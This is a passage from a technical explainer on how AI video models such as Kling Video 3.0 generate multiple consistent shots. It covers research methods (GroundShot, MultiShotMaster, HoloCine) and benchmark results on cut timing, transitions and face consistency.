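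The opening shot is often a poor source for that picture. Many scenes start wide, with faces only a few pixels across. If the second shot copies a face from there, the model has to invent most of it. GroundShot, the software that the researchers built, avoids this by generating the shots out of order:

1. A language model lists the people, objects and places in each shot and estimates how clearly each one will appear.
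2. The system generates the clearest shot of each recurring subject before the other shots that include it, as far as the needs of different subjects allow.
3. It cuts the subject out of the finished shot and checks the quality of the picture. For a place, it removes the people and reconstructs the background behind them.
4. The first picture to pass a strict check becomes the main reference. Later pictures can add an angle or expression but can't replace it.
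5. Once all the shots are ready, the system puts them back in story order.

Lai and colleagues tested Kling as one of three video generators that GroundShot could control, but they don't name the version. They used separate four-second clips without sound, so their results don't cover cuts within a single Kling run. For comparison, they had each generator make the shots in story order, using the previous shot's last frame with a visible face as the reference.

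The test used 54 scripts with 309 shots. The main score measures how closely recurring people and objects match their first detected appearance, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Kling, the last-frame method scored 0.355 and GroundShot scored 0.414. The background consistency score rose from 0.583 with the last-frame method to 0.688 with GroundShot.

Some of this improvement could come from extra attempts, because GroundShot regenerates shots that fail its checks. In tests with Vidu, the generator the researchers used most, GroundShot scored 0.426 with retries and 0.387 without them, compared with 0.346 for the last-frame method. Returning to story order lowered the score to 0.355, a larger drop than removing retries caused. This supports the idea that a clear early reference matters, at least for separately generated shots.

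One weakness in the evidence, though, is that the same team designed the system and the main score, which rewards resemblance to the first appearance. That is close to what GroundShot is designed to do. The researchers also asked 48 people to rate finished videos. GroundShot received 4.18 out of 5 for keeping characters consistent, against 3.62 for the best rival, but the ratings did not include the last-frame method. The study also did not test whether viewers judge a character against the first clear view.

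He and colleagues found a similar decline in longer stories. They tested four systems, not including Kling, on stories of up to 50 shots, and consistency fell sharply as the gap between a subject's appearances grew. Their own system, EntityMem, prepares and checks its portraits before generating any video, much as a Kling user prepares Elements. An AI judge scored it at 0.406 for keeping characters the same across shots, compared with 0.228 for the best of the other three. For objects, EntityMem scored 0.164, below the leading system's 0.203. The researchers suspect that the underlying video model had not learned to combine separate object pictures with a scene. Kling's model may behave differently, but creators can't assume that an Element works as well for a prop as for a face.

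For a scene made from several Kling clips, these findings favour preparing the Elements first and using the same ones in every clip. Making a new Element from the latest clip would again carry errors from one clip into the next. A creator who has only a written description of Grace can first generate a clear portrait, save it with a few more views as an Element, and then make the opening wide shot.

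## How can one model produce several matching shots?

Kling AI has disclosed little about how the 3.0 models work. Its launch press release credits an "integrated unified training framework" that covers text, images, sound and video, and a single architecture for both generation and editing. Kling AI's *All You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0* (2026) adds that the model processes text, images and audio "as a single stream of information". If these descriptions are accurate, one model produces picture and sound in one pass. The descriptions don't include the model's size, its training data or how it represents a cut.

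At launch, The Decoder found no technical documentation for 3.0 and pointed instead to a paper the Kling team had published in December 2025. Kling AI doesn't seem to have published a technical report on 3.0 since. Two November 2026 papers on multi-shot video, *CAST-Bench* and *Découpage*, still cite the press release and the December paper. Any account of how the 3.0 models might work therefore has to start with their predecessor and with published research on multi-shot generation, some of it by Kling staff.

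### The system behind Video O1

The Kling Team's *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the system that Kling sold as Video O1. A request passes through three components:

1. The Prompt Enhancer, a language model that can also read images, rewrites the request. It adds detail and brings the wording closer to the captions used in training.
2. The Omni-Generator, a diffusion model, turns noise into a compressed, low-resolution video. It converts words, reference images and reference videos into tokens, which are lists of numbers in a shared format. A patch of the new video can therefore draw on a word or on a patch of a photograph in the same way.
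3. A second diffusion model raises the resolution and adds fine detail. It consults the original prompt and references again, which could help with a logo too small for the first model to draw well.

The last component compares patches mainly within small neighbourhoods to save computation, so the Omni-Generator probably has to keep distant parts of a clip consistent.

The Kling Team first trained the generator on captioned videos and some examples that start from an image. It then fine-tuned the model on harder tasks, such as generating a video from references or editing an existing one, ending with a smaller set of high-quality examples. Next, people compared several videos made from the same request with different noise, and the team trained the model to favour the preferred versions, concentrating on movement and visual quality. Finally, the team trained a faster version that needs 10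 runs of the network per video instead of 150.

For reference tasks, the team searched the internet for images and videos that showed the same subject and checked that each person's identity stayed the same across them. Examples like these can teach a model that a face in a photograph and a face in a video belong to the same person, even when the pose and lighting differ.

According to the Kling report, the team also removed "abrupt scene changes and incoherent shot transitions" from O1's training data. Huang and colleagues blamed this kind of filtering for the single takes older models produced, but their evidence came from other developers.

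O1 could still go beyond single shots in some tasks. In the report's examples, it generates the shot before or after an existing video, or turns a grid of storyboard pictures into a sequence. The user supplies pictures or footage of the scene in these tasks. Kling AI lists multi-shot generation as unsupported in O1, so the ability to cut between shots based on a written description seems to be new in 3.0. To teach the model this, the developers presumably had to let some edited footage back into the training data.

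The team's evaluation used more than 500 test cases. Experts and professional annotators compared O1 with Google's Veo 3.1 on reference tasks and with Runway's Aleph on editing, without knowing which system made each video. The team reports that O1 did better on every quality it measured, including how well subjects kept their identity from different angles. These results are weak evidence about the 3.0 models because Kling designed the test, none of the criteria covered the timing of cuts, and O1 had no native sound.

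### What may have carried over to 3.0

Kling AI says it built the 3.0 series on O1 and Video 2.6, so the series probably keeps some of O1's design. The reasons in this table are inferences.

| Part of O1 | Why the 3.0 models may share it | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One generator for text, images and video | Kling AI describes 3.0 in similar terms | How the model handles sound |
| Prompt Enhancer | Automatic Multi-Shot needs some way to plan shots | Whether a separate model does the planning |
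| Several pictures of one subject | Elements still work this way | How the model connects an Element to a shot |
| Separate step to raise resolution | Kling sells the same models at several resolutions | Whether 1080p and 4K use this step |
| Removal of abrupt cuts from training data | Probably changed, since 3.0 can cut | What the new training clips contain |

The Prompt Enhancer would be especially useful in Automatic Multi-Shot. It could turn a paragraph about a breakfast conversation into a shot list, which the generator would treat like one written by the user. It could also decide that a calm scene needs only one shot, which would fit Kling's warning that the model may not cut at all. Kling 4.0 similarly expands prompts with what 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, calls "director thinking". Kling rewrote prompts both before and after 3.0, so the 3.0 models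 very likely do too.

### How one shot can draw on another

The Omni-Generator is a diffusion transformer, a type of network that relies on attention. This operation lets each patch of the video take information from other patches, including those in different shots.

For each patch, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful for the patch, the key represents what information the patch can provide, and the value holds the information itself. The network compares each patch's query with the keys of all the others and scores each comparison. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those proportions.

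Suppose the network is updating a patch of Cindy's sleeve in the fourth shot of the train scene. The patch's query scores 3 against her sleeve in the second shot, 1 against Mike's coat and 0 against the window. The standard conversion, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, gives weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the updated patch takes most of its information from her earlier sleeve. A real clip has many thousands of patches, and the network repeats this process in many layers and in every denoising pass.

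When a model generates all the shots together, both views of the sleeve start as noise and influence each other as they become clearer, so they can settle on the same shade of green. A later close-up can also influence the wide shot that opens the scene. This may reduce the problem that Lai and colleagues addressed by generating the clearest shot first, because no single shot has to serve as the source for all the others.

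Attention makes this sharing possible, but it works only if the network learns in training that Cindy's sleeve should match across a cut, that her pose can change and that Mike's coat should stay different. The network also needs information about when each patch appears, because attention alone doesn't account for order.

### Marking a cut with a gap in time

*MultiShotMaster* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple way to signal to a network where one shot ends and the next begins. The method starts with a single-shot generator of about one billion parameters and changes how it represents time. Wang did the work during an internship at Kling, and five of the paper's ten authors also contributed to the Kling-Omni report.

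Like many transformers, their generator uses rotary position encoding. This method groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point (x, y) on a flat surface. It then rotates the point by an angle that depends on the patch's position:

x′ = x cos(t·f) − y sin(t·f)

y′ = x sin(t·f) + y cos(t·f)

Here, t is the position in time and f is the rotation speed, or frequency, of that pair. Some pairs rotate faster than others. Other pairs encode height and width in the same way.

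When the network compares a query at time t₁ with a key at time t₂, the score depends on the difference between their rotation angles, (t₁ − t₂)·f, and therefore on how far apart the two patches are in time. Patches that are close together tend to get more attention, which helps keep movement smooth within a take.

This becomes a problem at a cut, because the last frame of one shot and the first frame of the next have consecutive positions, just like neighbouring frames in a continuous take. The encoding contains no signal that the picture should suddenly change.

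Wang and colleagues add a small jump at each cut. For shot number i, the angle becomes (t + i·φ)·f, where φ is 0.5. A clip with three shots of four positions each, counting the first shot as number 0, would look like this:

| | Shot 0 | Shot 1 | Shot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| Positions with the jump | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |

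Neighbouring positions are still 1 apart within a shot but 1.5 apart across a cut. If a query pair and a key pair are identical before rotation and have a length of 1, their contribution to the attention score is the cosine of the angle between them, in radians.

| Frequency of the pair | Neighbours in the same shot | Neighbours across a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fast) | cos 1 = 0.54 | cos 1.5 = 0.07 |
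| 0.1 (slow) | cos 0.1 = 0.995 | cos 0.15 = 0.989 |

The fast pair changes sharply at the cut, which gives the network a clear signal. The slow pair hardly changes, so the network can still connect Cindy's hair in one shot with her hair in the next. The jump produces a cut only because the network learns to associate it with a change of view during training on videos with several shots. Users can set the number and length of the shots by choosing where the jumps go. The method adds no parameters to train.

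The software also compresses each shot separately, so frames from either side of a cut don't blend together. Each shot uses its own caption and a general caption that describes the characters and setting. This is more convenient than Kling's Custom Multi-Shot, which ignores the general prompt, so the creator has to repeat shared details.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of the system without the jump, so that only the captions indicated the cuts. The average timing error rose from 1.72 frames to 4.68, or from about 0.11 to 0.31 seconds at the system's 15 frames a second. The similarity of people and objects between shots barely changed, at 0.491 with the jump and 0.486 without it on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In this system, the jump mainly controls when the cuts happen, while the shots stay consistent mainly because of the attention between them.

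EchoShot, a system for portrait videos, uses a similar idea. According to *Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* (2026), it also shifts the rotation at shot boundaries and links each shot to its own caption.

### Connecting a reference image to one shot

MultiShotMaster also uses positions to control when and where the subject of a reference image appears. Suppose a creator has a portrait of Cindy and wants her on the left side of the picture in the second shot. The software divides the portrait into patches and processes them along with the video. It gives those patches a time within the second shot and spreads their positions over the box where Cindy should appear. The video patches in that part of the shot then attend more to the portrait because their positions are similar to those of its patches.

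The portrait usually has more patches than the box, so the software places them at fractional positions. Counting from 0, column k of a portrait W columns wide goes to horizontal position x₁ + k(x₂ − x₁)/W, where x₁ and x₂ are the left and right sides of the box. If the portrait has eight columns and the box runs from 10 to 14, the columns go to 10, 10.5, 11 and so on up to 13.5. The rows work the same way.

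To move Cindy across the frame, the user places several boxes at different times. The software copies the portrait once for each box and averages the copies after the attention step. A background image covers the whole frame and uses the time of the first frame in its shot.

Position alone doesn't fully stop a reference from influencing other shots, so Wang and colleagues block some of the connections. Every part of the video can still draw on every other part, but each shot can use only the references assigned to it. For example, a photograph of Mike has no direct effect on a close-up of Cindy.

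Both measures helped. The table shows how closely the generated video matched the reference images, again with 1 as a perfect match.

| Version of MultiShotMaster | Subjects | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.493 | 0.456 |
| Without blocked connections | 0.468 | 0.414 |
| Without reference positions | 0.425 | 0.363 |

*Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* explains that two other systems, HunyuanCustom and Stand-In, give references positions before the start of the video or outside the picture area. The model can use the references, but their positions don't assign them to a particular shot. In Kling, a creator can name an Element in the description of one shot, but Kling AI hasn't explained how the model links the Element to that shot.

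### How MultiShotMaster learned to cut

The training data consists of 5- to 20-second clips with one to five shots each, whereas the usual practice is to keep only single shots. Wang and colleagues used a detector to split films, television series, documentaries and other long videos at each cut, then joined shots from the same scene into clips. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote the captions, using the same label for each character throughout a clip.

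Examples with several shots and matching references take a lot of work to prepare. The researchers therefore first taught the model to use references with 300,000 single-shot examples, then trained it on 235,000 multi-shot examples. In a short final stage, they doubled the penalty for errors in areas that showed people and important objects. Teaching the model to handle references and cuts at the same time gave worse results on every measure they reported.

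They compared the finished system with CineTrans and EchoShot, which also generate several shots together, and with Phantom and VACE, which received reference images but generated each shot separately.

| System | References | Shots generated | Subject consistency | Scene consistency | Timing error, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiShotMaster | No | Together | 0.491 | 0.447 | 1.72 |
| CineTrans | No | Together | 0.437 | 0.389 | 5.27 |
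| EchoShot | No | Together | 0.425 | 0.346 | 3.54 |
| MultiShotMaster | Yes | Together | 0.495 | 0.472 | 1.41 |
| Phantom | Yes | Separately | 0.462 | 0.279 | Not applicable |
| VACE | Yes | Separately | 0.468 | 0.273 | Not applicable |

Phantom matched the reference images of subjects almost as well as MultiShotMaster (0.490 versus 0.493), but its settings varied much more from shot to shot. A good portrait can keep a face fairly stable even when the shots have no other connection. A picture of a room doesn't show what lies beyond its edges, so two separate runs can follow the same picture and still generate different walls there.

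The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating shots together, because the systems also use different underlying models and training data. CineTrans and EchoShot also generate their shots together, yet they had lower subject consistency than Phantom and VACE, although CineTrans and EchoShot received no references. The researchers designed the test themselves and used only 100 prompts for the comparison without references and 90 cases for the one with references. MultiShotMaster produces video at just 384 by 672 pixels, and it can confuse a subject's movement with the camera's.

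### Fewer connections between shots

Attention across a whole clip takes a lot of computation. If the model compares every position in time with every other, doubling the clip's length quadruples the number of comparisons. *HoloCine* (2025) presents a system that generates all the shots together but limits how information passes between them.

Within a shot, HoloCine compares all the frames with one another, because smooth movement depends on small differences between them. Between shots, it compares each frame only with a short summary of every shot, taken from that shot's first frame, because one frame from each earlier shot may be enough to match Cindy's face, clothes and carriage in her close-up.

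If a scene has five shots with 20 positions each, full attention makes 100 × 100, or 10,000, comparisons. HoloCine compares each position with the 20 in its own shot and five summaries, which makes 2,500 comparisons. With ten shots, the totals are 40,000 and 6,000, so the reduction grows as the scene gets longer. The researchers used this method to train on scenes of up to a minute with as many as 13 shots.

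HoloCine uses changes in the text description to signal cuts to the network. Each shot has access to the general prompt and its own description, but not to the descriptions of other shots.

The researchers tested these choices on a smaller version of the system. Both scores have a maximum of 1. The consistency score compares shots of the same character.

| Version | Accuracy of cuts | Consistency between shots |
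|---|---|---|
| Summaries between shots | 0.974 | 0.723 |
| Full attention between shots | 0.892 | 0.723 |
| No attention between shots | 0.968 | 0.676 |
| Full prompt available to every shot | 0.627 | 0.701 |

The summaries kept the shots as consistent as full attention did. When the researchers removed all attention between shots, the cuts stayed accurate but the characters changed. In their example, an old man becomes a visibly different person after a cut. The consistency score fell by only 0.046, probably because it compares the general content of the shots, and two different old men in similar scenes can score as alike. Even so, this is good evidence that attention between shots keeps the characters the same.

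A summary from the first frame could miss something that appears later. In Kling's living-room scene, Alan and the dog walk in after the first shot starts. Information about them could still reach the first frame through attention within that shot, but less directly.

HoloCine can also keep an object's original appearance when an action should have changed it. In one example, someone pours water into an empty glass, but the glass is empty again in the next shot. The same mistake would make Grace's half-eaten cookie whole again after a cut. A creator would need to check for missing changes as well as unwanted ones.

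### Making each shot separately

When a system animates a set of matching stills in separate runs, the stills are the only visual link between the shots.

In the *HoloCine* tests of this method, StoryDiffusion supplied the still pictures and the video model Wan 2.2 animated them. The combination was nearly as consistent between shots as HoloCine (0.736 compared with 0.751) and scored slightly higher for visual appeal. However, it was less stable within each shot, with a subject score of 0.849 compared with HoloCine's 0.945. In one example, it showed a woman with a boy instead of the requested close-up of her.

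Replacing a bad shot or building a longer scene is still easier when the shots are generated separately. Generating them together is most useful when they share details that no reference shows, such as the two sides of a train carriage.

### What this means for Video 3.0

None of this research proves how Video 3.0 works. MultiShotMaster is a plausible guide because it shares several authors with the Kling-Omni report and appeared two months before the 3.0 launch. But MultiShotMaster outlines plans for further development on the Wan models, which don't belong to Kling, and doesn't mention a future Kling product.

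Models can also mark a cut in several other ways. HoloCine changes which text each shot can attend to, ShotAdapter adds special tokens at the boundary, and CineTrans weakens the attention between shots. All of these methods could produce the same hard cut, so a finished Kling clip doesn't show which one the model used.

MultiShotMaster and HoloCine generate only pictures, while Video 3.0 also has to produce speech and background noise that can continue across a cut. If Mike keeps talking when the camera cuts to Cindy listening, the picture has to change at once while his voice continues. Kling AI says that one model generates both the pictures and the sound, but it hasn't explained how.

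## How well does Video 3.0 follow a shot list and keep people and settings steady?

Video 3.0 almost always makes the cuts that a text prompt asks for and places them close to the right moment. However, when the prompt asks for a dissolve, fade or wipe, the model nearly always produces a hard cut. Clothes, objects and rooms stay fairly steady across cuts, but faces change more. The main evidence is the MSBench test by Huang and colleagues.

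### What the scripts asked for

The test has 300 scripts. Of these, 125 are for four-second videos and 125 are for eight-second videos, all with two to four shots. The other 50 are for 15-second videos with four to six shots. Each script describes the setting and the recurring people and objects, then lists every shot's start and end time, camera angle, framing, camera movement, action and transition to the next shot. Huang and colleagues based many of the scripts on real footage, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro described shot by shot, and added invented ones to balance the topics and camera movements.

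Of the 522 transitions in the scripts, 228 are hard cuts and 294 are dissolves, fades or wipes. Ordinary films and television use a much higher share of hard cuts, so gradual transitions are overrepresented in the test.

All 14 systems generated one video for each short script. The nine systems that can make 15-second clips also ran the long scripts, which brought the total to 3,950 videos.

The researchers used Kling's official API and gave every system a text prompt built from the script's fields, including the time stamps. They don't state which Kling mode or settings they used, but they group Video 3.0 with models that generate several shots from one prompt, not with systems that take each shot's length as a separate input. This suggests that Video 3.0 received the timings in a single block of text, so a creator who sets the shot lengths in Custom Multi-Shot might get more accurate cuts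 than the test found.

The prompts included no start frames, reference images or Elements, so each system had to generate a person from a written description and keep that person the same. The paper cites Kling's guide to Video 3.0 and doesn't mention Omni, so its results apply only to Video 3.0.

### How software finds the cuts

Every other measurement depends on knowing where one shot ends and the next begins. Huang and colleagues combined two detectors, one for hard cuts and one for gradual transitions. When the type of a transition was unclear, they used Qwen3.8, an AI model that can answer questions about a video, to classify it.

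They tested this method on 150 videos in which people had marked 135 transitions. It correctly identified 58 of 59 hard cuts, 22 of 26 dissolves, 21 of 25 fades and 18 of 25 wipes. PySceneDetect, a commonly used detector, labelled every transition as a hard cut, so it could not have produced the later findings on dissolves.

A second check, of 84 videos, included Video 3.0, which was not in that sample. In this check, the method scored 0.930 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect. The score may be slightly too high because the person who did this check corrected the software's results instead of starting from scratch.

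### The number and timing of cuts

Video 3.0 produced the requested number of shots in 95% of the short videos, compared with 28% for Video 2.6 on the same scripts.

The timing score starts with the total error in seconds, E. Each shot contributes the distance between its requested and actual start, plus the distance between its requested and actual end. A misplaced cut therefore counts twice, because it ends one shot and begins another. If a shot is missing or the video has an extra one, E grows by twice that shot's length. A second missing or extra shot counts three times its length, and so on. Differences in the length of gradual transitions also add to E. The score then takes account of the length of the video, T:

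score = 100 × e^(−E/T)

Suppose a four-second script asks for a single hard cut at the two-second mark.

| What the model does | Total error, E | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts at 2 s | 0 s | 100 |
| Cuts at 2.3 s | 0.6 s | 86 |
| Cuts at 2 s and again at 3 s | 3 s | 47 |
| Never cuts | 6 s | 22 |

Video 3.0 averaged 82.4 on the short scripts. In the four-second example, a cut about 0.4 seconds off target would give that score. Typical hard cuts are probably closer to their targets, because the average also includes videos with the wrong number of shots and scripts with a gradual transition. For example, when Video 3.0 replaces a one-second dissolve with a hard cut in an eight-second video, the missing second alone lowers the score to 88.

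| Short scripts, scores out of 100 | Video 2.6 | Video 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested shot changes that appear | 34.7 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| Cut timing | 31.7 | 82.4 | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| Type of transition, where one appears | 35.0 | 39.7 | 80.2 | 90.0 |
| Content in the right shot | 69.8 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| Camera control | 30.0 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 56.2 |

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and the open-weight model MiniMax H3 had the two highest overall scores on the short scripts, but both scored far below Video 3.0 on timing. Only MultiShotMaster scored higher than Video 3.0 on timing, with 87.0, and it receives the shot lengths as numbers.

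Most of the improvement over Video 2.6 came in scenes that stay in one place. Video 2.6 made 52.3% of the requested shot changes when a script moved between locations but only 11.5% when it didn't. In the simplest case, four-second scripts with one hard cut, it produced two shots for 15 of the 22 scripts that changed location and for none of the 37 that didn't. Video 3.0 made 98.3% of the changes between locations and 97.3% of those within one.

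### Dissolves that become hard cuts

Video 3.0 is much less accurate with gradual transitions than with cuts. Across the short scripts, it produced the right kind of gradual transition only 3.6% of the time. When it changed shots where the script asked for a gradual transition, it used a hard cut 96.3% of the time.

| Share rendered as requested (%) | Video 2.6 | Video 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 |
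|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut | 3.1 | 96.9 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Dissolve | 36.6 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 85.9 |
| Fade | 1.5 | 10.3 | 75.0 | 89.7 |
| Wipe | 12.7 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |

A detection fault is unlikely to explain this, since the same software found many dissolves in videos from the two rivals. It also found them in videos from Video 2.6, which rendered 17.5% of gradual transitions correctly. Kling's newer model is therefore worse at gradual transitions, even though it changes shots far more reliably. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn to render transitions by learning where to change shots, and they recommend training on clips with labelled transitions.

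The score for transition type can overstate how well Video 3.0 follows the transitions in a script. A system that made only hard cuts would score 37.5 on the short scripts, just below Video 3.0's 39.7. Video 3.0 scored 50.9 on the 15-second scripts, but about half of those transitions were supposed to be hard cuts, and it rendered only about 3% of the gradual ones correctly.

A creator who wants a dissolve will probably have to add it in editing software. A half-second dissolve overlaps the end of one shot with the start of the next, so both shots need half a second of spare footage. In the train scene, that would be hard to find in a two-second shot filled with dialogue.

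### Content and camera work

Qwen3.8 checked the content of each shot by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular object is visible. The scripts come with 6,127 of these questions, each linked to the shots where the answer should be yes. An event that belongs in one shot earns full credit there and half credit if it happens elsewhere in the video. Video 3.0 scored 87.1, within two points of Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3.

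Camera control was much weaker. Specialised software estimated the framing, angle and movement of each shot and compared them with the script, and missing shots scored zero. Video 3.0 scored 57.8, second to Seedance 2.0 at 58.1. Video 2.6 scored 30.0, partly because it left out more shots. On only the shots each model produced, Video 2.6 scored about 47 and Video 3.0 about 59.

The scoring rules give half credit for a framing that is one step too wide or too tight. They have no exact match for a handheld camera or one that tilts up and down, so a model that followed an instruction for either perfectly would still lose points.

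Huang and colleagues report camera scores for each instruction only as averages across all 14 systems. Among the shots that appeared, requests for an eye-level view scored 76.0 and those for a static camera 73.6. Requests for a camera that travels with the subject scored 26.6, those for an extreme close-up 26.2 and those for a tilted frame 14.3. When the systems made errors, they tended to produce wider framing than requested, eye-level views and a static camera. Video 3.0 may differ from these averages, but they suggest which instructions to check first in a draft.

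### Steady clothes and rooms, less steady faces

The test scores consistency separately for people and objects, settings, and faces. For each, it reports a validity rate (the share of relevant videos that the researchers could score) and a conditional score (the average quality of those videos alone). A video needs at least two detected shots to receive a score for people and objects or for settings. For faces, the software must also find the same person in two shots.

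| Conditional score (validity rate, %) | Video 2.6 | Video 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and objects | 81.9 (30.5) | 92.0 (97.7) | 94.1 (100.0) | 93.1 (97.7) |
| Settings | 82.7 (21.9) | 85.8 (97.4) | 86.1 (98.1) | 88.6 (93.5) |
| Faces | 66.0 (17.3) | 58.6 (77.8) | 78.3 (93.8) | 65.3 (96.3) |

Video 3.0 scores close to Seedance 2.0 on the first two measures but almost 20 points lower on faces. These results do not conflict, because each measure leaves something out.

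For people and objects, Qwen3.8 rates whether body shape, colours, materials and clothing stay the same. It ignores facial identity, so Cindy could return at the sixth second with a different face and still score well if her hair and coat were the same. In one of the researchers' examples, a woman's face changes after a cut while her clothes stay similar.

For settings, Qwen3.8 compares only the shots that should share a location. It checks the layout, fixed structures and surfaces, and ignores changes in lighting and viewpoint. The carriage could therefore go from morning light to dusk between two lines of dialogue without lowering the score, even though that would bother an audience as much as a different seat cover.

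To measure face consistency, software samples four frames a second, detects the faces and uses Qwen3.8 to pick out the right person. It then converts each face into a list of numbers. To compare two shots, it matches each face with the most similar one in the other shot, so that a profile isn't judged only against a front view. Hair and clothes have little effect on the result.

The comparison produces a similarity, x, which is 1 for identical lists. Even photographs of the same person usually fall well short of that, so the researchers stretch the scale:

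face score = 100 × (1 − (1 − x)^2.569)

A similarity of 0.3, a common threshold for accepting two faces as the same person, converts to a score of 60. Video 3.0's average score of 58.6 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.29, just under that threshold, while Seedance 2.0's 78.3 corresponds to about 0.45. Because these are averages, some faces from Video 3.0 may still pass the threshold.

Videos that people rated as fully consistent had an average similarity of 0.515, or roughly 84 on the stretched scale, so 100 is not a realistic target. Seedance 2.0 is fairly close to the level viewers accept, and Video 3.0 is far below it. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro each scored 57.9, so Video 3.0's weakness is common among commercial models.

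The validity rates widen the gap. In 22% of the relevant videos from Video 3.0, the software couldn't find the same person's face in two shots. Sometimes the person may have turned away or been too far from the camera, but a face that changed beyond recognition would have the same result. Huang and colleagues found that people consistently gave videos with this problem low ratings.

### Why Video 2.6's higher face score is misleading

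Video 2.6 scored 66.0 for faces, 7.4 points more than Video 3.0, but that score rests on little evidence. The validity rates work out to 14 of 81 videos for Video 2.6 and 63 of 81 for Video 3.0.

Most of the other 67 videos from Video 2.6 had no second shot in which to compare a face. The conditional score leaves out single-shot videos, so they can't lower it.

The remaining 14 scripts are also unlikely to be typical. An older model changed shots and showed the same person again on all of them, so they may be easier than the rest. Video 3.0 received scores for many more scripts, probably including harder ones with large changes of angle or framing.

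Hypothetical scores show how this could reverse the ranking. If Video 3.0 scored 75 on those same 14 scripts and 54 on its other 49, its average would be about 58.6, even though it kept faces steadier than Video 2.6 on the scripts they share. The paper doesn't give separate scores for those shared scripts, so the real breakdown is unknown.

The 7.4-point gap could also easily be due to chance in which scripts happened to qualify. If scores for individual videos typically vary by 20 points around the average, an average of 14 videos has a standard error of more than 5 points.

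Multiplying the validity rate by the conditional score counts every missing comparison as zero. This gives 11.4 for Video 2.6 and 45.6 for Video 3.0, which better indicates how often a creator would get a usable scene with the same face in it. But the difference comes almost entirely from the missing shots, so these figures still don't show whether faces became steadier or less steady between the two versions.

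This caution applies less to the comparison with Seedance 2.0, which had both a higher validity rate and a higher conditional score. Leaving out failed videos therefore can't explain its lead, and counting them as zero widens it from 20 points to 28.

### How well the scores match human judgment

Five people trained in computer vision rated samples of the videos using the same criteria as the software. For each measure, Huang and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when software and people put the videos in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Huang and colleagues also ranked whole systems by their average scores. The last column is a rough conversion of a related statistic from the paper, and guessing would give 50% in that column.

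| Measure | Single videos | Whole systems | Pairs of videos in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Cut timing | 0.82 | 0.98 | 84% |
| Camera control | 0.66 | 0.87 | 74% |
| Faces | 0.63 | 0.68 | 74% |
| People and objects | 0.46 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Settings | 0.39 | 0.85 | 64% |

The findings on cuts and transitions are therefore reliable even for individual videos, but the scores for people and settings are much less so. If the software scores the background at 90 in one take of the train scene and 80 in another, a viewer might well prefer the second.

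Averaging over many videos removes some of this noise, particularly for settings. But Video 3.0 trails Seedance 2.0 by only 2.1 points on people and objects, which is too small a gap to rely on, and the 0.3-point gap on settings is a tie. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.8 with a different AI judge, the two judges' scores for individual videos correlated at only 0.46 and 0.47 on these measures, though the overall ranking of the systems hardly changed.

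Three people also compared pairs of videos made from the same script and chose the better one. The ranking of systems based on their choices correlated at 0.87 with the test's overall ranking. For individual pairs, the overall score matched a person's choice 67.1% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 77.0% of the time.

These choices also hint at what viewers care about. The weights that best fitted them were 0.41 each for motion and for following the script, 0.10 for picture quality and 0.08 for consistency. Equal weights matched the choices about as well, so the exact figures mean little. Still, they suggest that someone watching a short clip once, with the sound off, may not mind a changed face, although it would be a problem for a director who has to cut that clip into a longer story.

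### Overall scores and 15-second clips

The overall score gives equal weight to picture quality, motion, following the script, and consistency. On the short scripts, Video 3.0 came third with 74.3, behind Seedance 2.0 (79.6) and MiniMax H3 (78.9). It stayed third each time the researchers recalculated the ranking with a different random selection of scripts.

Most of the 5.3-point gap between Video 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 comes from two weaknesses: gradual transitions (about 2.5 points) and faces (about 2.3 points). For a creator who never uses dissolves, the two models are fairly close except on faces.

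On the 15-second scripts, the leading systems were closer together.

| 15-second scripts | Overall | Picture quality | Motion | Following the script | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 79.5 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 88.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 76.4 | 65.5 | 90.6 |
| Video 3.0 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 | 85.1 |
| Wan 2.6 | 77.1 | 87.2 | 77.8 | 61.7 | 81.5 |

Video 3.0 followed long scripts better than any other system. Its timing score fell from 82.4 to 74.5 on these scripts, while Seedance 2.0's fell to 51.8 and MiniMax H3's to 42.7. Video 3.0 also scored highest for putting content in the right shot, at 89.1. These results are the strongest reason to use it for a scene with five or six planned shots.

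Its face score, which counts missing comparisons as zero, rose from 45.6 on the short scripts to 67.9 on the long ones. The increase probably reflects fewer zeros rather than steadier faces, because a person has more chances to face the camera at least twice in four to six shots. Seedance 2.0's score also rose and stayed well ahead at 85.6.

Picture quality was Video 3.0's other weak point. On the short scripts it even scored lower than Video 2.6 for aesthetics, 89.3 to 95.7. People's ratings varied more on this measure than on any other, and the software's scores matched theirs only moderately.

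The test used just 50 long scripts, so small differences between systems are uncertain. The 95% interval for Video 3.0 runs from 76.1 to 78.7 and overlaps the intervals of all three rivals in the table. Kling could also have updated the model behind its API since the test.

### A second test, with sound and more shots

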